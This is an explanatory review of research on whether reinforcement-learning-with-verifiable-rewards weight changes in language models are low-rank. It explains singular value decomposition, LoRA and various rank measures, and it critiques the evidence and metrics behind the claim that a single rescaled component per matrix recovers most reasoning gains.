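# Are the gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards concentrated in a few low-rank components of a model's weights?

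## What does it mean to say that a gain sits in a low-rank part of the weights?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model writes attempts, a checker scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make attempts like the correct ones more likely. A model has billions of weights, and researchers disagree about how much of the resulting change matters. In October 2025, Cai, Cao and colleagues reported in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that keeping only the strongest component of the change in each weight matrix preserves almost all of the improvement in reasoning. Judging that claim requires knowing what a weight matrix does and what counts as a component of its change.

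### Weight matrices and one step of training

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A weight matrix W is a table of numbers that turns one vector x into another, h = Wx. Each entry of h is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with the weights taken from one row of W. Models have dozens of layers. In the usual design, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) counts seven such matrices per layer: four in the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and three in the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. There are non-linear operations between the matrices, so the whole model does not behave like a single matrix.

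*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large RLVR run by the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a rule-based program scored them. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final result in a fixed format, such as a box, so that the program could compare it with the known solution. For coding problems, the program ran the code against test cases.

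GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, then turns each score into an advantage, which is the answer's reward minus its group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the average, so the rewards for that question don't change the weights.

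The algorithm then updates the weights. For each token of each answer, it computes the gradient, meaning how each weight would have to change to make that token more likely, and multiplies it by the answer's advantage. All tokens in an answer share the same advantage, whether they belong to the decisive step of a proof or to filler. The algorithm adds up the results and changes the weights slightly. To keep the change small, GRPO stops reinforcing a change in a token's probability once it passes a set ratio, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek's run lasted 10,400 steps, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

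Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers. *DeepSeekMath* writes SFT and GRPO in the same form, as a coefficient times the gradient for each token. In SFT the coefficient is always 1, so training gives equal weight to every token in the given answers, including tokens the model would hardly ever have produced. In GRPO the model generates the answers itself, and the coefficient depends on the reward and is negative for answers that score below their group's average.

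### The change in a matrix and its components

The base model is the model before the RLVR run. For each weight matrix, the weight change ΔW is the trained matrix minus the base matrix W₀. Given an input x, the trained matrix outputs (W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + ΔWx, which is the base matrix's output plus ΔWx. A researcher can therefore split ΔW into parts, add only some of them to the base model, and test the resulting model.

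The pieces in question are rank-1 matrices. A rank-1 matrix needs only two vectors, u and v: the entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of u times the j-th entry of v, and the usual notation is uvᵀ. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-1 matrices that add up to it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such a sum in a standard form:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

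The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ … are the singular values. Each u is an output direction and each v is an input direction. These vectors all have length 1, and the vectors within each set are perpendicular to one another. The term with the largest singular value, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, is the leading component, and the other terms in ΔW are the remaining components.

The standard measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The squared singular values add up to the same sum as the squared entries. No rank-1 matrix is closer to ΔW in this norm than its leading component.

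A 3×3 case with singular values 3, 2 and 1 shows what the cut leaves:

```
               0  2  7                                 2  4  4
ΔW  =  1/3  ×  2  6  2      leading component = 1/3 ×  2  4  4
               5  2  0                                 1  2  2
```

The leading component has v₁ = (1, 2, 2)/3 and u₁ = (2, 2, 1)/3, so each of its rows is a multiple of (1, 2, 2). The whole ΔW has norm √(9 + 4 + 1) ≈ 3.74, and the leading component has norm 3, or 80% of that. Most measures of concentration use squared norms, which give a share of 9/14, or about 64%. Cai and colleagues multiply the leading component by a factor α, which raises its norm to that of the whole ΔW without changing its directions. In this example, α would be about 1.25.

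The leading component measures how far the input points along v₁, multiplies the result by σ₁, and adds that much of u₁ to the output, so it can only add multiples of u₁. In the small example, the input (1, 2, 2) lies exactly along v₁, and the leading component adds (6, 6, 3), just as the full ΔW does. The input (2, 1, −2) is perpendicular to v₁, so the leading component adds nothing, while the full ΔW adds (−4, 2, 4).

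The damage from discarding the remaining components depends on which inputs the matrix receives and what later layers do with its output. The Frobenius norm accounts for neither, since it weights every input direction equally, whether or not text ever produces inputs in that direction. We therefore can't tell from ΔW alone whether one component carries a gain in accuracy, and have to build the reduced model and test it.

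### LoRA, and how many components "one component" is

A training method can also restrict the weight change to a low rank in advance. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA* to make fine-tuning use fewer computing resources, freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains only an added product BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, with r far smaller than both d and k. The product is a sum of r rank-1 matrices, so its rank cannot exceed r however long training lasts. B starts at zero, so training starts from the unaltered base model. Hu and colleagues guessed that the weight change in fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic rank", and found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices allow ranks up to 12,288.

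A rank-1 LoRA update and the leading component of a weight change have the same algebraic form, a single output direction paired with a single input direction. Researchers extract the leading component after training that did not restrict the rank of the change, whereas rank-1 LoRA restricts the update to this form during training.

In both cases "rank-1" means one component per matrix, not one for the whole model. Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights that is often used in this research, has 36 layers according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). With seven matrices per layer, it has 252 leading components, each with its own pair of directions. These components also act in sequence, since what one layer adds to its output changes what the next layer receives. A rank-1 update is still small compared with the full model. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, Thinking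 Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that a rank-1 update across all matrices contains about 3 million numbers, or about 0.04% of the model.

### Four claims that share a vocabulary

"RLVR is low-rank" can mean that the weight change is numerically low-rank, that its leading component alone is enough to produce the gain, that training a low-rank update from the start is enough to produce it, or that the weights move along a single line during training. Papers often present evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

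Numerical low rank is a property of ΔW alone, so one can check it without running the model. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) studies a chess-reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning through LoRA, which limited the updates to 32 directions in each of 280 matrices. Their effective rank, a count in which weak directions weigh less, averaged 2.5. Without such a limit, the rank can be much higher. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning effectively changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, yet the change was nearly full-rank in almost every matrix. A matrix with few non-zero entries can still have full rank, as in the case of one with ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

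Whether the leading component is enough depends on how the model behaves when only that component is kept, and it can be enough even when the norm of ΔW is spread over many components. In one of the runs by Cai and colleagues, the leading component had only about 19% of the norm of ΔW before rescaling, yet the model rebuilt from it matched the fully trained one on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A leading component can also have nearly all of the norm and still miss the gain. If the top singular value of the 3×3 example were raised from 3 to 100, the leading component would have almost the whole norm. But if the gain came from what the matrix did with inputs along (2, 1, −2), keeping only the leading component would lose all of it.

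Training a low-rank update from the start tests whether an update of that rank can produce the gain. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so a good rank-1 update exists in that setting and training can find it. This does not show that unconstrained training produces a low-rank update, since many different weight changes can produce the same accuracy. The result is therefore consistent with the nearly full-rank changes that Mukherjee and colleagues measured. Conversely, if the leading component of a finished ΔW suffices for the gain, then a good rank-1 update must exist, but training restricted to rank 1 might not find it, because full training may have needed its extra freedom to settle on those directions.

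Rank can also describe the path a weight matrix follows during training, instead of its change ΔW at a single step. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, save the model at every training step. For each matrix, they flatten the ΔW from each step into a row, stack the rows and apply SVD to the stack. If a single direction accounts for nearly everything in the stack, the matrix has moved along nearly a straight line. That direction has as many entries as the matrix, and it can have any rank when folded back into a matrix. If training adds a hundredth of the 3×3 ΔW at each of a hundred steps, for example, the path is straight but the change has rank 3 throughout. The path can also bend while the change has rank 1 at every step, if its input and output directions slowly turn. Wei and colleagues make this point about earlier work by Cai and colleagues, who compute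 a separate SVD at every saved step, so the directions may rotate between steps.

### Enough for the gain, or needed for it

A component is sufficient if adding it alone to the base model produces the gain. It is necessary if removing only that component from ΔW makes the gain disappear. These properties require separate experiments, and because models are non-linear, one result does not guarantee the other. For example, two parts of ΔW can each produce most of the same improvement, in which case either is sufficient and neither is necessary.

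*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both experiments on robot-control models, using the top four singular directions of each matrix instead of the top one, and only in one group of the models' modules. For a model called π0.5, keeping only the top four directions preserved nearly all of the performance. With those directions removed, the remaining components made the model perform worse than it had before reinforcement learning on five of six benchmarks.

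The same paper's results for a second model, GR00T, are less clear-cut. Recovered gain is the reduced model's improvement over the base model as a fraction of the full improvement. In one setting, the score was 62.4 before training and 81.6 with the full change to those modules. Keeping only the top four directions of the change gave 81.2, a recovered gain of 98%, and removing them gave 65.2, or 15%. In another setting, training raised the score from 75.6 to 84.8. Keeping only the top four directions recovered 91% of that gain, but removing them still left 61% of it.

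## What did the experiment behind the rank-1 claim do, and what did it show?

The claim that one component per matrix is enough rests on a sufficiency test that Cai and colleagues ran on finished models. In each weight matrix they replaced ΔW with its rescaled leading component:

W₀ + α σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, with α = ‖ΔW‖ / σ₁

They did no further training and gave the rebuilt model the same questions as the fully trained one.

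The authors call ‖ΔW‖ the L2 norm, but they must mean the Frobenius norm, because they report that the leading component has only a fraction of the norm of ΔW. The L2 norm of a matrix can also mean its largest singular value, which is the same for ΔW and its leading component. With that norm, α would always be 1 and the rescaling would change nothing. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) write the same formula with the Frobenius norm in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*.

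### Which models and which algorithms

Cai and colleagues reported eight models and seven algorithms in October 2025, then 13 models and 10 algorithms in the abstract they published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Another version of the paper has the old numbers in its abstract and the new ones in its introduction.

Both algorithm totals include methods other than reinforcement learning. The original seven are five related reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO, RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO) plus SFT and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The last two are comparisons, and the rank-1 result does not hold for them. The list of ten adds two more comparison methods and Spiral, which trains a model by having it play games against itself. The evidence for the claim therefore comes from six algorithms. The headline average of 99.17% is the same in the version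 with eight models and the version with 13, so the authors probably did not recompute it when they added runs.

Cai and colleagues ran RLOO, GRPO and DAPO training themselves, mostly on DAPO-Math-17k, a collection of math problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and training stopped once the average reward had not improved for five steps in a row. The RLOO run, the GRPO run and one DAPO run started from Qwen3-8B-Base. Other DAPO runs used models with 7 to 32 billion weights, including one Llama model and one GLM model. For PPO and Dr. GRPO, they used models that other groups had trained and released.

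### What the rebuilt models could do

The tests were MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the Minerva and GSM8K mathematics sets, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rebuilt models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. In the RLOO, GRPO and DAPO runs, the rebuilt model sometimes scored higher than the fully trained one.

The base model got one geometry problem wrong, about the area of a small triangle inside a larger one, while the fully trained model and the rebuilt model both gave the correct answer, 8. Both correct answers began with "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me", but the fully trained model then used vectors and the rebuilt one used coordinates. The shared opening fits another finding, that the first 20 tokens of a rebuilt model's answer are enough to bring the base model close to full performance.

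Cai and colleagues also tested other components one at a time. The leading component gave the highest accuracy, and components with smaller singular values gave lower accuracy. Several of the next-largest components still improved reasoning substantially on their own. They infer that these components, although perpendicular to one another, change the model's behaviour in much the same way. If they are right, the leading component may be sufficient without being necessary, but they describe no test that removes it alone. They also don't say how much they amplified each component. Scaling a weak component up to the norm of the whole ΔW takes a larger factor than scaling a strong one, which could affect the ranking.

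Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The rebuilt models did slightly worse than the full ones early in training but matched them later. The researchers suggest that gradients point in scattered directions at first and settle into a common direction as training goes on.

Cai and colleagues' most detailed figures come from a run on Kuhn poker, a very simple two-player card game. Qwen3-4B-Base played both sides and learned from wins and losses. They measured how often the model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and also tested it on the math benchmark MATH-500, though it had trained on games.

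| Share of training completed | Win rate, full model | Win rate, leading component only | MATH-500, full model | MATH-500, leading component only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 2% | 45% | 45% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 52% | 51% |
| 20% | 13% | 15% | 56% | 58% |
| 30% | 27% | 25% | 61% | 61% |
| 40% | 43% | 44% | 64% | 64% |
| 60% | 52% | 52% | 68% | 68% |
| 80% | 61% | 59% | 73% | 71% |
| 100% | 65% | 62% | 77% | 77% |

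The rebuilt model scores within three points of the full model on both tests at every stage. Most of the differences are too small to interpret. A single pass over the 500 problems in MATH-500 has a sampling error of about two points.

### Relative accuracy is not recovered gain

In the abstract, Cai and colleagues describe their main result as "recovering over 99% of performance gains". But they define and plot relative accuracy, which is the rebuilt model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's. A model can have high relative accuracy without recovering any gain, because the base model can already solve many of the problems.

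Wei and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B-Base's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 73.9% before RLVR to 88.5% after. The base model therefore has a relative accuracy of 73.9/88.5, or 83.5%, without any RLVR. Relative accuracy on this benchmark thus ranges only from 83.5%, if none of the gain from training is recovered, to 100%, if all of it is.

If r is the rebuilt model's relative accuracy and b is the base model's, then

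recovered gain = (r − b) / (1 − b)

The share of the gain that a rebuilt model fails to recover is therefore its shortfall in relative accuracy multiplied by 1/(1 − b), which is about 6 here. A rebuilt model with 99.17% relative accuracy would have recovered 95% of the gain.

The same calculation is possible for other runs. Cai and colleagues give no base scores in their tables of training stages, but their scores after 5% of training can stand in for them. Those models have already improved somewhat, so b is a little too high and the recovered gain a little too low. The last column of the table below is hypothetical and shows what the headline average of 99.17% would mean if it held for that run on that benchmark.

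| Run | Starting score | Final score | Relative accuracy at the start | Recovered gain if r = 99.17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, MATH, base model at the start | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 67.4% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 74.9% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 83.5% | 95.0% |
| Cai and colleagues, MATH-500, 5% of training at the start | | | | |
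| Qwen3-8B-Base | 62.25 | 80.95 | 76.9% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 74.30 | 91.75 | 81.0% | 95.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 64.20 | 91.75 | 70.0% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.25 | 97.50 | 93.6% | 87.1% |

For most of these runs, the correction lowers the headline figure from 99% to between 95% and 97%, so the claim still holds. The exception is the distilled DeepSeek model, which was already very good at these problems. It had only about six points to gain, so a rebuilt model could lose an eighth of the improvement and still have a relative accuracy above 99%.

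A model's starting score in one paper is a poor guide to its starting score in another. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 73.9% in Wei and colleagues' tests before any training, but 62.25% in Cai and colleagues' tests after some training, presumably because the problems, prompts or sampling differed. Ratios between scores also become unstable when the scores are very low. On HMMT 2025, a hard competition, Wei and colleagues' smallest model scored 0.8% before training and 0.4% after, which gives the base model a relative accuracy of 200%.

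Only the poker run has the actual scores for the rebuilt model needed to calculate the recovered gain directly. Measured from the model at 5% of training, the leading component recovers (62 − 3)/(65 − 3), or 95%, of the final gain in win rate and all of the final gain on MATH-500. The results are noisier at earlier checkpoints. On MATH-500, the rebuilt model has 98% relative accuracy after 10% of training but recovers 86% of the gain, and after 20% it recovers 118%.

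### A direction amplified fivefold

A different problem is that the rescaling makes the one direction kept in each matrix about five times as strong as training made it. In Cai and colleagues' DAPO run, the leading component has 19.3% of the norm of the whole change (under 4% of the squared norm), so matching that norm takes an α of about 5. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) use the same rescaling in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* and note that it amplifies the direction it keeps.

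Cai and colleagues varied this strength by multiplying the rescaled component by a further factor λ, where λ = 1 is the standard test. Accuracy rose quickly with λ, levelled off, and peaked near λ = 0.7. If the leading component had the same 19.3% share in that run, its natural strength corresponds to λ ≈ 0.19, and accuracy peaked at about 3.6 times that strength. Since accuracy climbs fast and then flattens, the unamplified component may well give part of the gain, but Cai and colleagues do not discuss that point on the curve or report how much of the gain it gives.

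If the leading component produced the whole gain in the trained model, adding it back at its original strength should be enough. If it has to be several times stronger, the remaining components also contributed to the gain, and amplifying the leading direction compensates for their absence. The single-component test supports the same conclusion, since several other components also improved reasoning. This account fits Cai and colleagues' interpretation, that the large components share a common effect, better than the idea that the rest of ΔW is noise.

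Ye and colleagues state that the leading component would be too small to have an effect without rescaling. They infer this from the singular values and do not report testing it by measuring accuracy. The robot-control results in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* are some evidence against it, since the paper describes no rescaling of the top four directions. Rescaling is evidently not always necessary, although these results are for four directions rather than one, and for robot control rather than mathematics.

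Another worry is that a push of the right size might help in any direction. Ji and colleagues have the best evidence against this. They trained a language model with DAPO, extracted the leading component of each matrix's change, rescaled it, and blended it into Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles images as well as text. They then repeated this with other directions of the same norm. On MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the results were:

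| What they transferred | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.00% |
| The full change | 76.70% |
| Leading component, rescaled | 81.00% |
| Random directions, same norm (average of ten runs) | 74.05% |
| Weakest directions, same norm | 73.10% |

Random directions did slightly worse than no transfer, so the choice of direction matters. Ji and colleagues also found that keeping 16 directions instead of one lowered the score to 78.30%. But these results are about how well a change transfers to a different model, and the component that transfers best may not be the one that produced most of the gain in the original model.

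### The comparison with other training methods

Cai and colleagues compared five training methods on MATH-500 and argue from the results that rank-1 sufficiency is distinctive of reinforcement learning. One of the five is on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them. Another is DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the model on a fixed set of paired answers, one better and one worse. The values of α below follow from their reported figures for the leading component's share of the norm.

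| Method | Average norm of ΔW | Leading component's share of the norm | Implied α | Relative accuracy, leading component | Relative accuracy, top 10% of components | Relative accuracy, top 50% | Relative accuracy, top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 8.8 | 62.25% | 74.5% | 88.25% | 93.25% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 9.6 | 56.4% | 71.5% | 80.25% | 89.25% |
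| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 13.0 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 12.25% | 46.75% |
| Distillation on fixed answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 7.9 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 23.25% |

The gains from DAPO appear to fit into one component per matrix, while those from SFT are spread across nearly all of them. The paper's introduction sharply distinguishes reinforcement learning from the other training methods, but its appendix more cautiously describes DPO and on-policy distillation as showing a weaker form of the same pattern. The DAPO scores are exactly 100.00% at every level of truncation, although the main text reports that rebuilt models sometimes beat the full one, so the authors may have capped the values.

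The SFT model's relative accuracy of 2.5% means that its rebuilt version solved at most 2.5% of the problems. The model started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which solved 73.9% of MATH problems in Wei and colleagues' tests before any further training. If the leading component had simply missed the gain from SFT, the rebuilt model would have scored about as well as the base model. Instead, adding the component destroyed nearly all of the base model's ability to solve these problems. The recovered gain is therefore far below zero, which is hidden when the result is reported as relative accuracy, because that measure cannot be negative. The DPO and on-policy distillation models also started from Qwen3-8B-Base, and their rebuilt versions probably scored below it too. For instance, if the full DPO model solved 80% of the problems, the rebuilt one solved about 50%.

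Rescaling could explain the collapse. In the SFT run, α is about 13, and it applies to a much larger change than in the DAPO run. Multiplying the average norm by the leading component's share gives a largest singular value of roughly 0.8 per matrix after SFT, and rescaling raises it to 10.75. In the DAPO run, rescaling raises it from about 0.002 to 0.01. The SFT model may fail because such a large change in one direction breaks it, in which case the failure would not be evidence of how its gains were spread over the components.

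The figures across methods fit this explanation. Relative accuracy with the leading component falls steadily as the average norm rises, from DAPO down to distillation on fixed answers. Relative accuracy doesn't track the leading component's share of the norm, since distillation on fixed answers has the second-highest share and the lowest relative accuracy. Cai and colleagues say in their main text that the changes from SFT and distillation are 10 to 100 times larger than those from reinforcement learning, but in their appendix the gap is about a thousandfold for SFT and two thousandfold for distillation. Part of the gap may come from the learning rate (the size of each update), which was ten times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning.

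Amplification can't explain all of the SFT model's loss of accuracy, however. The model still lost more than half of its accuracy when Cai and colleagues kept the top 90% of components. Because these are the largest components, they hold at least 90% of the squared norm, so restoring the full norm takes a factor of at most 1.05. This is better evidence than the rank-1 result that SFT depends on its smaller components. But the discarded 10% can have a norm of up to √0.1 × 10.75, or about 3.4 per matrix, which is more than 300 times the norm of the entire DAPO change. Removing that much from a model's weights could damage it regardless of which components hold its gains.

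It is also unclear how much SFT improved the model. Cai and colleagues write that SFT and distillation "struggle to consistently improve reasoning performance" even with the full weight change applied. If the fully trained SFT model was no better than its base, the comparison can't show that supervised gains are more spread out than reinforcement-learning gains, because there was no supervised gain to locate.

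A decisive control would repeat the λ test on the SFT model by adding the leading component to the base model at increasing strengths, including its natural strength, and comparing each score with the base model's. If accuracy rose above the base score and then collapsed, amplification would explain the collapse in the original test. If accuracy never rose, even though the full SFT model beat its base, the gain would have to depend on other components. A second version would train with SFT gently enough to produce a ΔW about as small as DAPO's, then truncate both in the same way. Adding random directions of the same norm would show how much damage comes from size alone.

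None of the follow-up papers ran this control. Ji and colleagues matched norms and tried random directions, but only with changes from reinforcement learning, and the robot-control experiments also covered only reinforcement learning. The closest test is Ye and colleagues' test of a Llama model trained with SFT, then GRPO, then more SFT on a stronger model's answers. When rebuilt from its rescaled leading components, the model scored 67.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 61.5% for the full model. (Models trained by reinforcement learning alone usually lost a few points on such tests.) A rescaled component from mostly supervised training therefore does not always severely degrade a model. Ye and colleagues do not report mathematics scores for the rebuilt model, so it is unclear whether it kept any of its reasoning gain.

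## Is the weight change itself low-rank?

The weight change is almost never low-rank in the strict sense, unless the training method forces it to be. But strict rank is a poor measure because it counts every non-zero singular value equally, however small. Adding 0.001 to each diagonal entry of the leading component in the 3×3 example raises its rank from 1 to 3, though the matrix has hardly changed. Researchers therefore use measures that account for the sizes of the singular values, and these can give very different results for the same matrix.

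### Several answers for one matrix

The 3×3 example has singular values 3, 2 and 1. The common measures score it as follows:

| Measure | How to compute it | 3×3 example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm share | Largest singular value ÷ norm of the matrix | 3/√14 ≈ 80% |
| Energy share | Largest squared singular value ÷ sum of all squared singular values | 9/14 ≈ 64% |
| Share of the sum | Largest singular value ÷ sum of all singular values | 3/6 = 50% |
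| Stable rank | 1 ÷ energy share of the leading component | 1.56 |
| Participation ratio | 1 ÷ sum of the squares of all energy shares | 2.0 |
| Entropy effective rank | Exponential of the entropy of the shares of the sum | 2.75 |
| 90% energy rank | Number of components needed to reach 90% of the energy | 2 |
| Threshold count | Number of singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 3 |

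The entropy effective rank treats each singular value's share of the sum as a probability. The shares here are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Their entropy, −Σ q ln q, is about 1.01, so the effective rank is e^1.01, or about 2.75. Three equal singular values would give exactly 3, and a rank-1 matrix would give 1. The participation ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the squared energy shares. The energy shares here are 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14, and their squares add up to 1/2, so the ratio is 2.

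Papers use different measures of how much of ΔW lies in its first component. Cai and colleagues use the norm share. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, uses the energy share. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, plot an "energy ratio", but its formula contains no squares, so it is the share of the sum. For the small example, these measures give 80%, 64% and 50%, respectively.

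The gap is far wider for matrices of realistic size. Suppose a matrix has 4,096 singular values, the largest is 19.3% of the norm (the average in Cai and colleagues' DAPO run), and all the others are equal. The leading component then has 3.7% of the energy and 0.3% of the sum of the singular values. The stable rank is 27, the participation ratio about 620 and the entropy effective rank about 4,076, so one could truthfully describe the matrix as using 27 directions or nearly all of them.

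### Few weights, nearly full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models from before and after training and found that reinforcement learning changes few weights, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% of them unchanged. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by at most 0.00001. For some of the reinforcement learning models, the result depends on this cutoff. In one trained with PPO, 81% of the weights count as unchanged at the standard cutoff, but only 52% at a cutoff a thousand times stricter. For DeepSeekMath's GRPO model, the same change in cutoff lowers the share only from 68.5% to 68.1%.

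They found that the average rank of ΔW was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum in each of four models. Two had gone through preference training (DPO and a related method, KTO), which is not RLVR. The other two had learned from their own answers to problems with checkable solutions. The GRPO model averaged 99.4%, and the model trained with PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate steps, averaged 99.5%.

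A weight change can alter few entries and still have nearly full rank. For example, in an identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) with 4,096 rows and columns, only 0.02% of the entries are non-zero. Each row has its 1 in a column where every other row has a 0, so no combination of other rows can reproduce it, and the rank is 4,096. All the singular values equal 1, so the leading component has no more energy than any other. Conversely, a change to every weight can have a rank of only 1, as when the matrix is filled with ones.

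Scattered changes are much closer in rank to the identity matrix, which has full rank, than to the matrix of ones, which has rank one. In *GeoRA*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared random matrices whose entries were mostly zero with dense random matrices and found that the singular values fell off in almost the same way. Sparsity, meaning that few entries change, is therefore no evidence of low rank.

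Training only some of the weights can be enough to produce the gain. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a PRIME run from the same starting model, but froze every weight that the first run had left unchanged. The new model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, against 69.8% for the original run, and 90.5% of its weights matched those from the original run. This method can't replace the first run, which is needed to identify the weights to train. But the result means that one can describe the useful part of a weight change compactly without using low rank.

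### One large singular value and a long tail

Ye and colleagues plotted all the singular values of ΔW for models trained with RLVR. In nearly every matrix, the first singular value is much larger than the others. The next few drop quickly, and the rest decline slowly and almost linearly. This long tail holds nearly all the energy. In Cai and colleagues' DAPO run, the leading component also has only a small share of the energy.

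Ye and colleagues infer from the steady decline of the tail that the tail is a systematic product of training rather than random noise. The inference is weak, because the singular values of a large square random matrix also decline in nearly a straight line over most of their range. The tail may well have a function, but its shape can't establish that.

Zhang and colleagues also examined a full RLVR update and, like Ye and colleagues, called its spectrum heavy-tailed. They concluded that the update is highly compressible, whereas Ye and colleagues stressed how much lies outside the first component. Both descriptions can fit the same spectrum, since a few hundred directions out of 4,096 may hold a large part of the energy while the first holds very little. In that case, the update could be compressed to a few hundred directions but not to one.

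Chen and colleagues tracked the leading component's share of the sum during RLVR in Qwen and Llama models. With full training, the share rose gradually in the early stage. With LoRA, it was higher and kept rising. They interpret this as LoRA making the leading component more dominant, which is why they use LoRA in their method for predicting later weights.

But part of the difference between LoRA and full training follows from LoRA's rank limit. A LoRA update of rank 32 has at most 32 non-zero singular values, so the largest must make up at least 1/32 of their sum, or 3.1%. In a full update with 4,096 singular values, the minimum is 0.02%. LoRA would therefore tend to score higher on this measure even if training spread its update as evenly as possible. The rise over time is better evidence that training concentrates the update, because the minimum stays fixed during a run. The chess model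 in *The Weight of Silence* is also better evidence, because its effective rank was far below the maximum LoRA allows.

### How pure noise scores

None of these numbers means much without knowing what a structureless matrix would score. Altaf supplied that comparison for each measure separately. For models that Altaf trained, the noise was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, meaning two sets of starting weights from before any training. For released models, it was a random matrix of the same shape. The main results come from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, and the table gives each count as a percentage of the highest possible rank:

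| Measure | Pure noise | Pretrained weights W₀ | ΔW from SFT on instructions | ΔW from text with shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 99.6% | 97.6% | 97.3% | 94.1% |
| Entropy effective rank | 92.8% | 84.6% | 81.6% | 74.5% |
| 90% energy rank | 71.6% | 59.0% | 54.1% | 44.0% |
| Participation ratio | 75.4% | 53.7% | 38.1% | 20.2% |
| Stable rank | 43.6% | 17.8% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
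| Energy share of the leading component | 0.6% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 9.0% |

By the threshold count, the SFT update is only 2% below noise, and Altaf admits first concluding from such figures that fine-tuning looks almost random. The same update is 12% below noise by entropy effective rank, 50% by participation ratio and 78% by stable rank. The measures differ in how heavily they weight the largest singular values. A threshold count gives the thousandth direction the same weight as the first, while the stable rank singles out the first. The figures are compatible because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail that holds most of the energy.

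Altaf's method compares each score with the score for noise but does not subtract noise from the matrix. The closest it comes to subtraction is counting the singular values that exceed the largest one in a random matrix of the same size. For the released version of Qwen3-8B, an average of 243 singular values per matrix exceed that threshold, so the strong part of the update has far fewer components than the full rank but many more than one. Removing the leading component has little effect. In the SFT run, it raises the stable rank only from 9.7% to 12.6%, still far below the 44% for noise.

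A low stable rank relative to noise is little evidence of what a model has learned. SFT on instructions, on Wikipedia articles and on Python code gave almost the same stable rank in this model, between 9.3% and 9.7%. The most concentrated update came from training on Wikipedia text with its words in random order, from which a model can learn little beyond how often each word occurs. In a second small model, training on that text put 21% of the update's energy into a single direction.

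Altaf also ran DPO twice, once with real preferences and once with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The first model learned to prefer the better answer in 65% of new pairs and the second stayed at chance, but their weight changes had similar stable ranks, 5.3% and 5.5%. Altaf also compared a released model with an unrelated one by accident, because the obvious base model turned out not to be its parent. The difference between those two models had a stable rank of 7.7%, close to the 8.0% of the true fine-tuning update.

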